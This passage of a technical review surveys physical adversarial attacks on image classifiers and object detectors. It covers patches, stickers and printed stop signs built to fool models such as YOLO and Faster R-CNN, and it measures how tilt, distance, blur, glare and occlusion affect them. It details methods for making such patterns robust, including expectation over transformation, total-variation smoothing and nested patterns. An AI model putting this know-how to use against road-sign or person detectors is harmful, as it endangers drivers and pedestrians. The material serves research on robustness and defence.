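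The patches were tested at tilts across a 180° range, in steps of 3°, and over distances spanning ten units, which the paper calls metres but says are arbitrary. The easy, middle and hard groups in the table are the three sets of five target labels.

| Views used to compute the patch | Easy labels | Middle labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt: 0° only | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Tilt: up to 20° either way | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
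| Tilt: up to 40° either way | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Tilt: up to 60° either way | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Distance: 7 only | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance: 6 to 8 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Distance: 5 to 9 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Distance: 4 to 10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The scores for tilt look low partly because the tested range includes views of the patch almost edge-on. A patch that always worked within 60° of straight ahead and never beyond would score only 0.67. On the same basis, the 0.34 for patches computed from straight ahead corresponds to a cutoff of about 31°, and 0.52 to a cutoff of about 47°.

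Adding tilted views to the calculation helped, but success still dropped steeply at about 60°, whatever range of tilts the researchers used, and by 70° it was zero in almost every case. They attribute this to foreshortening, the narrowing of a flat surface as it turns away. At 70° a patch appears only about a third as wide, so it covers fewer pixels in the picture.

Distance had no comparable cutoff. Switching from a single distance to a range of just 6 to 8 raised the score for the easy labels from 0.31 to 0.53. Within the range used to compute them, patches also did better close up than far away. Lennon and colleagues say this is probably because a closer patch looks larger, so it shows more detail, fills more of the picture and is more likely to cover the object that the classifier would otherwise recognise.

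In-plane rotation produced the sharpest contrast. As already described, the score for the easy labels rose from 0.08 for patches computed without rotation to 0.81 for patches computed with it. The paper gives the spacing of the tests as "60° intervals", but at that spacing, success in the upright position alone would have given a score of at least 0.14. The researchers therefore probably meant 60 intervals of 6° each. In that case, 0.08 is equivalent to a patch that always works up to about 14° either way and then stops working. A person holding a sign could easily rotate it further than that without noticing.

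Success rates along each axis looked much the same when tilt and in-plane rotation were combined as when they were tested separately. A patch that fools the classifier at every in-plane rotation is therefore no more likely to fool it at a 70° tilt.

These results come from white-box attacks on a general classifier. The researchers used no printer, camera or road sign and did not model changes in light, so a printed patch of the same kind would probably work only within narrower limits than they found. They also report only average success and leave the worst case to later work.

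### A printed patch in front of a webcam

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, ran a similar comparison with a printed patch. They used a webcam to film an indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. Their "global" patch is meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting any of these objects, even though it doesn't cover them. They turned the printed patch by up to 90° around each axis, then repeated the test digitally with a patch of the same apparent size.

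The study measured the patch's effect using *mean average precision*, a score for how completely and accurately a detector finds the objects in a scene. A lower score means the patch is working better. The patch kept its effect up to about 40° of tilt in either direction, but lost it beyond about 20° of in-plane rotation. The software that produced the patch had included rotation in its calculation.

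Both figures are lower than the best results in the simulation, where patches survived up to about 60° of tilt and, for the easy labels, worked at most in-plane rotations. Printing is an obvious suspect, but it can't explain the gap, because Schack and colleagues found the same limits with the digital patch, even though its effect was stronger overall. Several other differences could matter:

- The patch in the simulation had to produce one label from a classifier. The global patch had to suppress several detections elsewhere in the scene, and its influence weakened with distance from the object.
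- Lennon and colleagues computed their best patches for the full circle of rotations. Schack and colleagues say that their patch's calculation included rotation, but not how much. A narrow range would produce this kind of failure.
- A success rate counts whether the classifier gave the chosen label. Mean average precision also changes when the detector loses or regains some of the objects, so "the patch stopped working" has a different meaning in each paper.

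Even so, the studies all found that a patch computed with little or no in-plane rotation loses less of its effect when tilted than when rotated, as expected from the geometry. The size of the difference depends on the patch. Schack and colleagues also tested a "local" patch, which partly covers the object it is meant to hide, against the newer YOLOv5, this time recording the detector's confidence in the object. In the table, the paired figures are for turns in opposite directions, and the tilts are around the y axis.

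| Position of the local patch | Bottle | Cup | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Facing the camera | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Tilted 30° | 0 / 0 | 0.14 / 0 | 0.16 / 0.33 |
| Tilted 60° | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Rotated in-plane by 30° | 0 / 0 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.41 |
| Rotated in-plane by 60° | 0 / 0 | 0.69 / 0.06 | 0.78 / 0.22 |

The patch hid the bottle at every in-plane rotation in the table, but a 60° tilt brought the detector's confidence almost back to normal. For the cup and the racket, the direction of the turn made a large difference. Tilting the patch around the other axis weakened its effect on the racket more, with confidence back at 0.60 and 0.77 after only 30°. The researchers say the local patch works relatively well up to about 30° around every axis. None of their targets was a road sign, so the rough size of these limits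 is more useful than their exact values.

### Did distance matter at all in the classifier tests?

In their second 2017 paper, Lu and colleagues objected that cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and angle from the RP2 tests. The projection formula can be used to check this roughly. With the camera assumed above, the sign would be at least 62 pixels wide in all 15 stationary positions, almost twice the 32 pixels that a typical sign classifier takes, so the software would have shrunk every crop. A 10-centimetre sticker would end up about 4 pixels wide in the classifier's input whether the camera was 5 or 40 feet away.

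Lu and colleagues were largely right on this point. The stationary tests varied the tilt, the taper and the light, but hardly varied the amount of detail that reached the network. A camera with a longer focal length would strengthen their objection. The drive-by videos partly answer it. With the same assumed camera, the sign falls below 32 pixels beyond about 78 feet, so distance does remove detail in those frames. The stickers still worked in most of the sampled frames, although someone had cropped those frames too.

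Lu and colleagues also tried the altered signs on two detectors that did their own searching. As Zhao and colleagues summarise the result, attacks on classifiers did not carry over to YOLO or Faster R-CNN in their standard configurations. (Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels each one, while YOLO does both in a single pass.)

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published the first reply, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, in December 2017. They presented new stickers, two coloured rectangles for the top and bottom of a real stop sign. In a short video, YOLOv2 detected the sign only when the camera was close. They argue that a car that detects a stop sign from a few feet away probably can't brake in time. They give no success rates, and they concede part of the objection. To fool a detector, they had to simulate a wider range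 of conditions, and the pattern had to work wherever the sign appeared in the scene.

The full paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explains the changes to the attack. YOLOv2 divides the image into a 19-by-19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in total. The hiding attack fails if YOLOv2 detects a stop sign with enough confidence in even one box, so the new calculation finds the box with the highest stop-sign probability and lowers that probability. It also places and rotates the sign at random in each round, because the early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved from its original position in the image.

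The original size penalty in RP2 produced grainy patterns, which became less effective as the camera moved away. The researchers also replaced this with a penalty on *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The new penalty produced smoother patterns with larger areas of similar colour, which worked from farther away.

Each video starts 30 feet from the sign and ends when the sign leaves the camera's view. The table gives the share of all frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. The Faster R-CNN results are for a transfer attack, tested on the same videos.

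| Setting | YOLOv2, poster | YOLOv2, stickers | Faster R-CNN, poster | Faster R-CNN, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These results refute the claim that no physical pattern could fool a standard detector, but they don't show that the attack works over a car's whole approach. The paper gives no results for a clean sign filmed in the same way, so the detector might have missed the sign in some frames even without the pattern. Faster R-CNN also reported only detections with at least 80% confidence, a strict threshold that makes any sign easier to hide. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers the last 30 feet in about 0.7 seconds.

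The researchers report that the patterns failed in poor light, at long distances and at sharp angles, because the camera could still record the sign's shape, general colour and lettering, but not the finer pattern. They suggest that an attack under those conditions might have to change the sign's large features, for example by adding pieces to its edge to alter the outline. The stickers also did badly when part of the sign was outside the frame, while the poster did not, probably because some of its pattern was always visible.

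### Hiding from 25 metres away

Zhao and colleagues objected that these tests covered too short a distance. They cited a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 kilometres per hour on a dry road, more than twice the 30 feet (9 metres) in the earlier work. They filmed their own signs from 5 to 25 metres away, at tilts of 0°, 30°, 45° and 60°.

Their hiding attack on YOLOv3 succeeded more often when the sign was far away or steeply tilted. Its success rate averaged 89% at 20 to 25 metres, compared with 70% at 10 to 15 metres. Across all distances, it averaged 83% at 60°, compared with 60% from straight ahead. Distance makes the real sign harder to detect, which helps a pattern that only has to prevent detection.

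The detector might have missed the sign even without the adversarial pattern. Zhao and colleagues filmed a clean stop sign for comparison, and YOLOv3 detected it in 98–100% of frames at every angle up to 15 metres. At 20 to 25 metres, it detected the sign in 93% of frames from straight ahead but 72% at 60°. If every frame in which the detector would have missed the clean sign also counted as a success for the attack, removing those frames would lower the attack's success rate from 89% to about 87% at long range, and from 83% to about 81% at 60°. The correction is small, so the pattern accounts for most of the missed detections.

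The appearing attack showed the opposite trend, weakening with distance. A 60-centimetre poster made YOLOv3 report a stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day, at every angle tested. At 10 to 15 metres, the rate stayed above 70% only at angles up to 45°. From straight ahead, it stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. An appearing attack needs the camera to record the poster's pattern, so it weakens as the poster takes up fewer pixels.

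To cover such a range of distances, Zhao and colleagues put one pattern inside another. YOLOv3 searches for objects at three scales, and they targeted only the one for small objects, which relies on the fewest pixels and is therefore the easiest to fool. They adjusted the whole pattern when the simulated poster was far away and small in the image, but only the centre when it was close and large, so that the centre would work at short range and the full poster at long range.

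Their hiding attack worked better when it was calculated with the simulated sign in realistic street scenes instead of random backgrounds. With the camera straight ahead at 5 to 25 metres, its average success rose from 31% to 53% on YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN. Disturbing the detector's internal layers as well as its final output brought a smaller gain on YOLOv3, from 53% to 60%.

Zhao and colleagues then filmed the signs from a car, starting 25 metres away. On the straight road the car drove past the sign, and at the crossroads it turned left, which changed the viewing angle more.

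| Attack and speed | Straight road | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| Hiding, 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |
| Appearing, 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
| Appearing, 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |

Speed made little difference to the hiding attack. As in the earlier tests, it worked better from far away, while the appearing attack worked better close up. These percentages again include all frames, even those in which a clean sign might have gone undetected.

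### A test from 2025

*The Outline of Deception* describes TSEP-Attack, an untargeted attack on classifiers that places a thin computed ring around the edge of a sign so that its symbol or lettering stays clear. The researchers trained four classifiers (GTSRB-CNN, MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50) on TSRD, a collection of 58 kinds of traffic sign. Their GTSRB-CNN shares its name with the model that Eykholt and colleagues attacked, but it is a different model because the name here refers only to the network's design.

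They computed the patterns on GTSRB-CNN, printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, both head-on and at 15° to either side. They cropped the photographs before classifying them. All four models read the clean signs correctly under the same conditions, so the success rates need no correction for errors on clean signs.

| Model tested | Type of attack | Success rate on photographs |
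|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | White-box | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 | Transfer | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 | Transfer | 46.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | Transfer | 43.3% |

The researchers printed the patterns that had transferred best as digital files, so these rates are probably higher than a random selection would give. On GTSRB-CNN, success was about the same at all three angles but fell with distance. The researchers suspect the small size of the prints was partly responsible for the drop.

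The result was stable across angles, but this is weak evidence about steep tilts because a 15° turn hardly changes the sign's width. The distances were also short. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so a sign printed on it looks about as large at 1.5 metres as a full-size stop sign does at 5.4 metres, or 18 feet. The 2017 stationary tests included distances more than twice that and angles four times as steep. A longer range would be a hard test for this design because the ring is about 4% of the image's width. On a full-size stop sign, that is roughly 3 centimetres, or between two and three pixels at 40 feet with the camera assumed above.

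## Signs held in the hand and shown live

Holding a sign in the hand changes its distance, tilt and rotation, and also causes problems that are rare with a sign on a post. The hand shakes, which blurs the image. It can also bring the sign too close for the camera to focus, bend the paper, or turn a glossy surface until it reflects a lamp. When a white sheet suddenly fills much of the picture, a camera with automatic exposure darkens the whole frame.

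### Motion blur

A camera collects light for a short time to make each frame, and anything that moves during that time leaves a streak. For a sign moving sideways, the length of the streak is:

blur in pixels = focal length × speed × exposure time ÷ distance

A sign 1 metre away moving at 0.5 metres per second would blur by about 8 pixels (1,000 × 0.5 × 1/60 ÷ 1), given the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier and an exposure of 1/60 of a second, which is plausible indoors. Most networks take a smaller image than the camera produces. If the software reduces a frame 1,080 pixels high to 224, the blur shrinks to under 2 pixels.

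The blur matters only relative to the size of the pattern's details, and distance doesn't change that ratio because both shrink together in the image. In this example the sign moves 8.3 millimetres during the exposure, so details much narrower than that merge with their neighbours along the direction of movement, however many pixels the camera has.

The table applies the formula to three illustrative speeds, with the same camera, distance and exposure. The last column is for an A4 sheet, 21 centimetres wide, that the software has cropped and reduced to the 32-pixel input of a typical sign classifier.

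| Speed | Movement during the exposure | Blur in the camera's frame | Blur after reducing 1,080 pixels to 224 | Blur in a 32-pixel crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 1.7 mm | 1.7 pixels | 0.3 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| 0.5 m/s | 8.3 mm | 8.3 pixels | 1.7 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| 2 m/s | 33 mm | 33 pixels | 6.9 pixels | 5.1 pixels |

A sticker that covers an eighth of the sign's width is 4 pixels wide in the 32-pixel crop. It would blur only a little at the two lower speeds, but a fast wave would smear it over more than its own width. Fine patterns would blur badly at much lower speeds. Brighter light allows a shorter exposure, and in 1/500 of a second even the fast wave moves the sign only 4 millimetres.

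Schack and colleagues used software to test the loss of detail, smoothing a picture of their indoor scene by different amounts. Under heavy smoothing, YOLOv3 did equally well with and without the patch. The patch began to suppress detections only when the picture kept more detail. Poor focus should have a similar effect, except that it spreads each point in every direction.

An attacker can prepare for blur by including it among the simulated views in expectation over transformation (EOT). Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) did this for road signs in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated camera shake with blur and distance with lower resolution, along with the usual changes in rotation, perspective, colour and noise. They placed the sign in street scenes at widths from 1% to 50% of the picture. Only a fifth of the simulated signs were narrower than 10%, because the calculation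 may fail to settle on a pattern when the sign is very small.

The attacks targeted YOLOv5, and most of the patterns were computed on a 40 km/h speed-limit sign. The appearing attack started from a blank image and was meant to make the detector report a speed limit of 5. The results were filmed on a sunny day from a vehicle travelling at 20–30 km/h, at distances of up to 30 metres and angles of up to 30°.

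| Attack | Frames | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 824 | 96.5% |
| Untargeted | 525 | 90.5% |
| Targeted, from 40 to 60 | 645 | 92.9% |
| Appearing | 630 | 60.5% |

A pattern computed this way can still fool a classifier when the camera moves. But these rates are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the simulated blur contributed. A moving hand blurs the sign much as a moving camera does, but the background stays sharp.

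### Bending paper and cloth

A slight curl in a sheet of paper shifts the printed pattern very little once the software has stretched the crop to its standard size. Curling an A4 sheet evenly until its left and right edges each lean back by 30° moves any part of the pattern by at most about 1% of the sheet's width (ignoring perspective). In a 32-pixel input, that is about 0.3 pixels. Curling the sheet into a half-cylinder moves some parts by about 10% of the width, or more than 3 pixels.

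Cloth bends less predictably. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, computed a pattern for a shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. To learn how a shirt deforms, they printed a checkerboard on one and filmed people walking in it. Software found up to 128 corners of the checkerboard in each frame and matched them between frames. The researchers then fitted a *thin-plate spline*, a formula for how far each point (x, y) moves:

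shift = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + sum over corners i of cᵢ × U(distance to corner i), where U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms move, stretch or skew the whole shirt, as a change of camera position might. The sum adds local bends around the corners. The researchers fitted the formula separately for horizontal and vertical shifts, then included these deformations in EOT. They also blurred the simulated pattern and adjusted its colours using 960 pairs, each made up of a colour on screen and the same colour printed on cloth.

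For comparison, they computed a pattern by the same method without the bending. They also tested a patch that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed for a flat board in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). For the test, they recomputed this patch on their own videos and printed it on a shirt at the same size as their own pattern. The table gives the share of test frames in which each attack succeeded. The filmed tests used 24 videos and 928 frames.

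| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed with bending | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Computed without bending | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Patch from Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |

Both detectors were more than 97% accurate on people in ordinary clothes at the setting used, so ordinary missed detections can explain little of this. Simulating the bends raised the success rate against YOLOv2 in filmed tests by 20 percentage points, but the detector still found the wearer in many frames. In close-up videos, the success rate was 63% for a person running in place, 53% for one crouching and 32% for one sitting, which covers more of the pattern. A sheet of paper held by both edges bends less than a shirt, and one glued to cardboard hardly bends, so bending should weaken a hand-held sign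 less.

Xu and colleagues also varied the total-variation penalty. With a light penalty, the attack succeeded in 82% of digital frames but only 51% of filmed ones. A heavier penalty produced a smoother pattern, which succeeded in fewer digital frames (74%) but more filmed ones (57%). The researchers suggest that a camera may not capture the sharper pattern well.

### Glare, exposure and coloured light

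Too much light can erase a pattern through *clipping*, which happens when part of the image is brighter than the camera can record. If two neighbouring areas have brightness values of 200 and 240 on a scale that ends at 255, making the picture 30% brighter should raise them to 260 and 312, but the camera records 255 for both and the difference disappears. Overexposure can clip the whole sign, while glare clips only the area that reflects a lamp or the sun, and that area moves as the hand turns the sign.

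At night, the success rate of Jia and colleagues' untargeted attack fell below 60% at 15–20 metres, in views within 30° of straight ahead. They blame direct light reflected from the sign for covering the pattern. Their targeted attack almost failed in the dark within 10 metres. The success rate of their hiding attack also fell, to below 70% in some views at 10–15 metres.

To isolate the effect of brightness, Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and varied the light in the room from 4 to 61 lux, which is dim to moderate indoor lighting. They tested a global patch, which is meant to suppress detections across the whole scene. Once the light was bright enough to clip the picture, the detector did as well as it had without the patch. Dimming the light made no significant difference. When they changed the brightness in software instead, the patch worked at every level.

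The local patch, which overlaps one object, mostly behaved the opposite way. The table gives YOLOv5's confidence in three of the objects, so a lower number means a more effective patch.

| Condition | Bottle | Picture of a person | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, normal light | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Patch, 6 lux | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Patch, 15 lux | 0 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Patch, 61 lux | 0 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

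Brighter light helped the patch hide the bottle and the person but made it much worse at hiding the racket. The researchers suggest that the smaller patch may have had fewer bright spots that clipped, and they call for more tests. They give readings without the patch only for normal light, so the 0 for the racket at 6 lux could be partly because the racket was hard to see in the dark.

Coloured light also caused failures. The global patch stopped working well under hues between 200° and 300° on the colour wheel, roughly blue to magenta. The local patch was weakest under reddish light, at hues of about 10–30° and above 300°. The researchers think this may be because the photographs used to develop the detectors and patches include few red and violet scenes.

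They then tried to reproduce the coloured light in software. They trained a small neural network on 23 pictures of the scene to find the changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that best matched a real photograph. The detector's mean average precision was 0.40 on the real photograph and 0.14 on the imitation, so the patch looked far more effective in the simulation than it was in the room. The paper's figure of "up to" 64% for the gap between physical and simulated results comes from this comparison, where the difference of 0.26 is about 64% of 0.40, allowing for rounding. The figure is based on one coloured light in one indoor scene and is not an estimate of the usual gap. The comparison does show that an attacker who varies colours only in software can badly overestimate how well a printed patch will work.

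### Boards, patches and signs in front of a running detector

Thys and colleagues tried to hide a person from YOLOv2 with a printed board about 40 centimetres square, held in front of the body. To compute the pattern, they ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians and placed the pattern at a fixed position in each box it drew around a person. They randomly varied the pattern's size, brightness, contrast and noise, and rotated it by up to 20° either way. The most effective version lowered the detector's *objectness* score, which measures how likely a box is to contain any object.

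Of the people the detector found in digital test photographs without a patch, it found 26% with this patch inserted and 87% with a patch of random noise. It still found 78% with a version of the patch that lowered only the score for the label "person".

Thys and colleagues don't report how often the printed board worked. They write that it seemed to work "quite well" on film, and that holding it in the correct position seemed to be important because the calculation had always put the patch in the same place on the body. This is a weakness for an intruder, who can't see the camera's output and so can't tell whether the board is too low, whereas someone giving a demonstration can watch the screen and move the board until the box disappears. Xu and colleagues tested the patch only on cloth, so the 18% they measured for it on a shirt doesn't establish how well the rigid board works.

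The patch in Lee and Kolter (2019), *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, can hide objects without touching them. It is designed to increase YOLOv3's total error over every object in the picture. On digital images, it lowered the detector's mean average precision from 40.9% to 7.2% at the confidence threshold normally used for live detection. Lee and Kolter then printed the patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam in natural light, with the detector running live.

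The webcam results are described through example images, with no success rate. The patch had less influence on distant objects. When it was at the side of the scene, it had to be enlarged to hide objects, and it still failed on those the detector recognised with enough confidence. It could hide a moving object, but only "so long as the patch itself is stable". The demonstration is therefore better evidence of how a patch works when taped to a wall than when moving in someone's hand.

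Schack and colleagues generated their global patch with a method whose original digital calculation rotated the patch by no more than 10° in-plane and 5° around the other two axes. If they kept those settings, the narrow range is a likely reason the patch failed beyond about 20° of in-plane rotation.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, designed full-size stop signs that make Faster R-CNN report a person or a sports ball, and an untargeted one meant just to prevent a correct reading. They changed only the red area, so that people could still read the white word STOP. They used EOT to optimize the signs over random positions, rotations and sizes, and attacked the label in every region that the detector proposed.

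Chen, Cornelius and colleagues planned a demonstration for a conference in London in August 2018, where the audience could hold these signs in front of a running detector at different distances and angles. Their abstract, *Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detectors*, describes the plan but gives no results from it, and the full paper has no hand-held test. Both report drive-by videos, and the full paper adds indoor photographs from 15 positions like those in the RP2 tests.

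The photographs compare strong patterns with weaker ones that keep the sign closer to its normal colour.

| Pattern | Photographs with the intended label | Photographs with any error |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, "person" | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Strong, "sports ball" | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Strong, untargeted | Not applicable | 11 of 15 |
| Weak, "person" | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Weak, "sports ball" | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
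| Weak, untargeted | Not applicable | 8 of 15 |

All six signs failed to fool the detector at 5 feet and 60°, where it reported a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.70. Chen and colleagues explain that they had not simulated this kind of tilt. A visitor holding the sign could easily have turned it that far.

The table also counts only the label with the highest confidence, but a detector can report two things in the same place. With the strong "person" pattern, it reported a stop sign in three of the 15 photographs, although "stop sign" was the top label in only one. A visitor watching the screen would have seen both labels in the other two.

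In the drive-by tests, the researchers put a real stop sign beside each altered one and drove towards the pair at 5–15 miles per hour, starting about 200 feet away. They analysed every frame.

| Strong pattern | Frames | Intended label | Nothing detected | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 190 | 214 | 1 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 161 | 284 | 0 |
| Untargeted | 367 | Not applicable | 361 | 0 |

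In the remaining six frames of the untargeted test, the detector reported a bird. It found the real sign in every frame, so distance and poor light can't explain the missed detections. It correctly detected the altered signs in only one of 1,217 frames. The altered signs were much less reliable at producing a chosen label, which appeared in 47% of frames for "person" and 36% for "sports ball".

Public demonstrations often provide less to check. Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* describes a video in which YOLO misses an altered stop sign in "almost all the frames", which could mean 85% or 99%. Hammel, an independent consultant, reports failure more openly in his talk slides, *Adversarial Attacks in the Real World*. One of his altered images made a classifier read a stop sign as "speed limit 50" with 99.9% confidence, but when he photographed it with a phone,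 the classifier read "Stop" with 97.6%. He then switched to larger stickers and searched for good positions in a virtual scene. The live part of the talk also used a simulation, for legal and practical reasons, so it did not test a printed sign held in the hand.

### How much a live demonstration proves

A live demonstration with a printed sign is good evidence that the error is possible, because the pattern has passed through a real printer and camera. If the sign moves, an uncut video also shows more views of it than one photograph could. Estimating how often the sign works is much harder.

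One problem is that a presenter can watch the detector's output and move the sign until the detector is fooled, whereas a sign bolted to a post can't be adjusted this way. Suppose a sign fools the detector in only 40% of positions, and the presenter tries five unrelated ones. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The presenter can then hold the sign there, and the audience sees a steady stream of errors. This need not be dishonest, since it is natural to move a sign until the demonstration works. Editing a video to include only the successful attempts has the same effect.

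Even a perfect record leaves room for failures. If a sign fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, and the answer is close to a simple fraction:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 30 successes in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% by the statistical *rule of three*, or 9.5% by the exact formula. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

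The rule applies only to independent trials, and neighbouring video frames are far from independent because they are nearly the same picture. A webcam that records 30 frames per second produces 30 "successes" from one second of holding a sign still. The "sports ball" drive has the same problem on a larger scale. Its 445 frames with no stop sign detected all come from one approach to one printed sign in one car park, and another day's light could change many of them together. They would put the highest failure rate at 0.7% only if each frame were a separate trial.

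The result of a live demonstration can also depend on which detector is running. A presenter normally uses the one for which the pattern was computed. When Chen and colleagues gave their 15 photographs of the strong "person" sign to other detectors, one version of Faster R-CNN still found a stop sign in all 15, while another found it in only one.

In a more informative test, several people would move the sign in ways fixed in advance, without seeing the detector's output. Each person would repeat the movements with a clean sign. The researchers would keep every recording, treat each pass as one trial however many frames it contained, and repeat the test with other cameras and in other rooms.

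## Covering part of the sign or part of the patch

A person who holds up a sign usually covers some of it with their fingers, and the effect depends on which part they cover. Covering the adversarial pattern removes evidence for the wrong label, while covering the sign's own lettering or outline removes evidence for the right one. In an invented example, a sticker on a stop sign makes a classifier read "Speed Limit 45". The sign's own features add 6 to the score for "Stop", the sticker adds 8 to the score for "Speed Limit 45", and covering half of either removes half of its contribution.

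| Covered by the hand | Score for "Stop" | Score for "Speed Limit 45" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 8 | Speed Limit 45 |
| Half of the sticker | 6 | 4 | Stop |
| Half of the lettering and outline | 3 | 8 | Speed Limit 45 |
| Half of both | 3 | 4 | Speed Limit 45 |

A hand over the lettering raises the wrong label's margin from 2 to 5, so a later change of angle or light is less likely to restore the correct label. Real networks don't combine evidence this simply, but each effect should usually go in the same direction. Covering a real sign's lettering helps a hiding attack because it leaves less of the sign for the detector to find. An appearing attack has no real sign to cover, so a hand over the poster will normally weaken it.

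Researchers have measured these effects with grey squares, random rectangles, scattered blank pixels, and real branches and billboards, but none of these studies put a real hand over a printed adversarial sign. A hand has gaps between the fingers, casts a shadow and moves with the sign.

### Hiding a growing share of the patch

The most direct measurements come from a defence. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021) computed patches that filled 5–7% of a picture and made a classifier give one chosen wrong label. Their software finds the region with the most influence on the output, draws a box around it and pastes the contents of the box into two other pictures. If both get the same label as the original, the software treats the region as a patch, blanks out a random share of the pixels in the box and classifies the original picture again.

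The table gives results for four collections of pictures. ImageNette contains ten of ImageNet's categories, CelebA contains faces and Places365 contains scenes. The two "attack survives" columns, calculated from the paper's detection rates, show how often a detected patch still produced the attacker's label. The other columns show the share of all attacked pictures that the classifier labeled correctly.

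| Pictures | Attack survives, 25% blank | Attack survives, 50% blank | Correct label, 25% blank | Correct label, 50% blank | Correct label, 100% blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16% | 0.1% | 58% | 69% | 75% |
| ImageNette | 65% | 4% | 35% | 91% | 94% |
| CelebA | 3% | 0.1% | 42% | 46% | 48% |
| Places365 | 17% | Under 0.1% | 63% | 74% | 75% |

Blanking half of the pixels stopped nearly every patch, and on three of the four collections a quarter was usually enough. But the classifier did not always return to the right label. In one example, a patch made it label a picture of a drumstick "toaster", and blanking the patch changed the label to "monitor". The box that covers the patch fills about 20% of the picture, several times the patch's area, so it can also hide much of the object. Accuracy fell most for faces, where the classifier has to tell 307 people apart.

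Scattered blank pixels break up the pattern across the whole patch, whereas a hand hides one part and leaves the rest intact. Covering half of a patch with a hand might therefore weaken the attack less than the blank pixels did, especially if the visible half produces most of the patch's effect on the classifier.

Chen and colleagues also printed a patch, placed it beside a mobile phone and filmed about 430 frames. The classifier gave the attacker's label in 80% of them. This time a second neural network filled in the blanked pixels with an estimate of what was behind them. With a quarter of the pixels replaced, the classifier labelled 82% of the attacked frames correctly, compared with 17–42% for digital patches repaired in the same way. The researchers think the printed pattern is easier to disrupt because the camera has already altered it. Accuracy rose to 95% with half of the pixels replaced,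 but fell back to 82% with all of them replaced, because the box was larger in this test and left too much for the network to fill in. The video shows one patch and one phone, so the exact percentages may not apply to other patches or objects.

Tests of smaller patches give some idea of how much pattern an attack needs. In *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), McCoyd, Park and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with patches computed separately for each picture and position. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels succeeded on 80% of the pictures, and patches of 4 by 4 pixels, a quarter of the area, succeeded on 19%. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) reports a similar decline for attacks on detectors, though it tested only eight pictures. Patches of 100 by 100 pixels succeeded more than 90% of the time, but those smaller than 60 by 60 never succeeded more than 50% of the time.

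*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) found a much smaller drop in success. Shrinking one patch from 50 by 50 pixels to 10 by 10 lowered its success rate from 84% to 69%. But this is a generous test, because a picture counted as a success if the patch caused an error at *any* position on a dense grid. A small uncovered part of a patch could still work if it happens to be in a very good place. All three papers tested smaller patches, not partly covered ones. An attacker who computes a small patch can fit the whole design into it, but covering half of a patch leaves only part of its design visible.

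How widely the pattern is spread across the sign also affects how well it works when partly hidden. In the 2018 tests of stop signs on detectors, a poster kept working when part of the sign was outside the frame, while a pair of stickers did badly. A hand over one sticker would hide a large part of the pattern but would leave most of a full-size poster visible.

### Clean signs behind branches and blocks

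Covering part of a sign can also cause an error without any adversarial pattern. For *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to photograph ordinary signs in cities, some partly hidden by trees, billboards and other objects. A YOLO11x model trained on 11,000 pictures of fully visible signs was 95% accurate on visible signs and 64% accurate on partly hidden ones. It performed particularly badly when more than 50–60% of the sign was hidden. Two other models trained on visible signs were 56% and 52% accurate on partly hidden ones.

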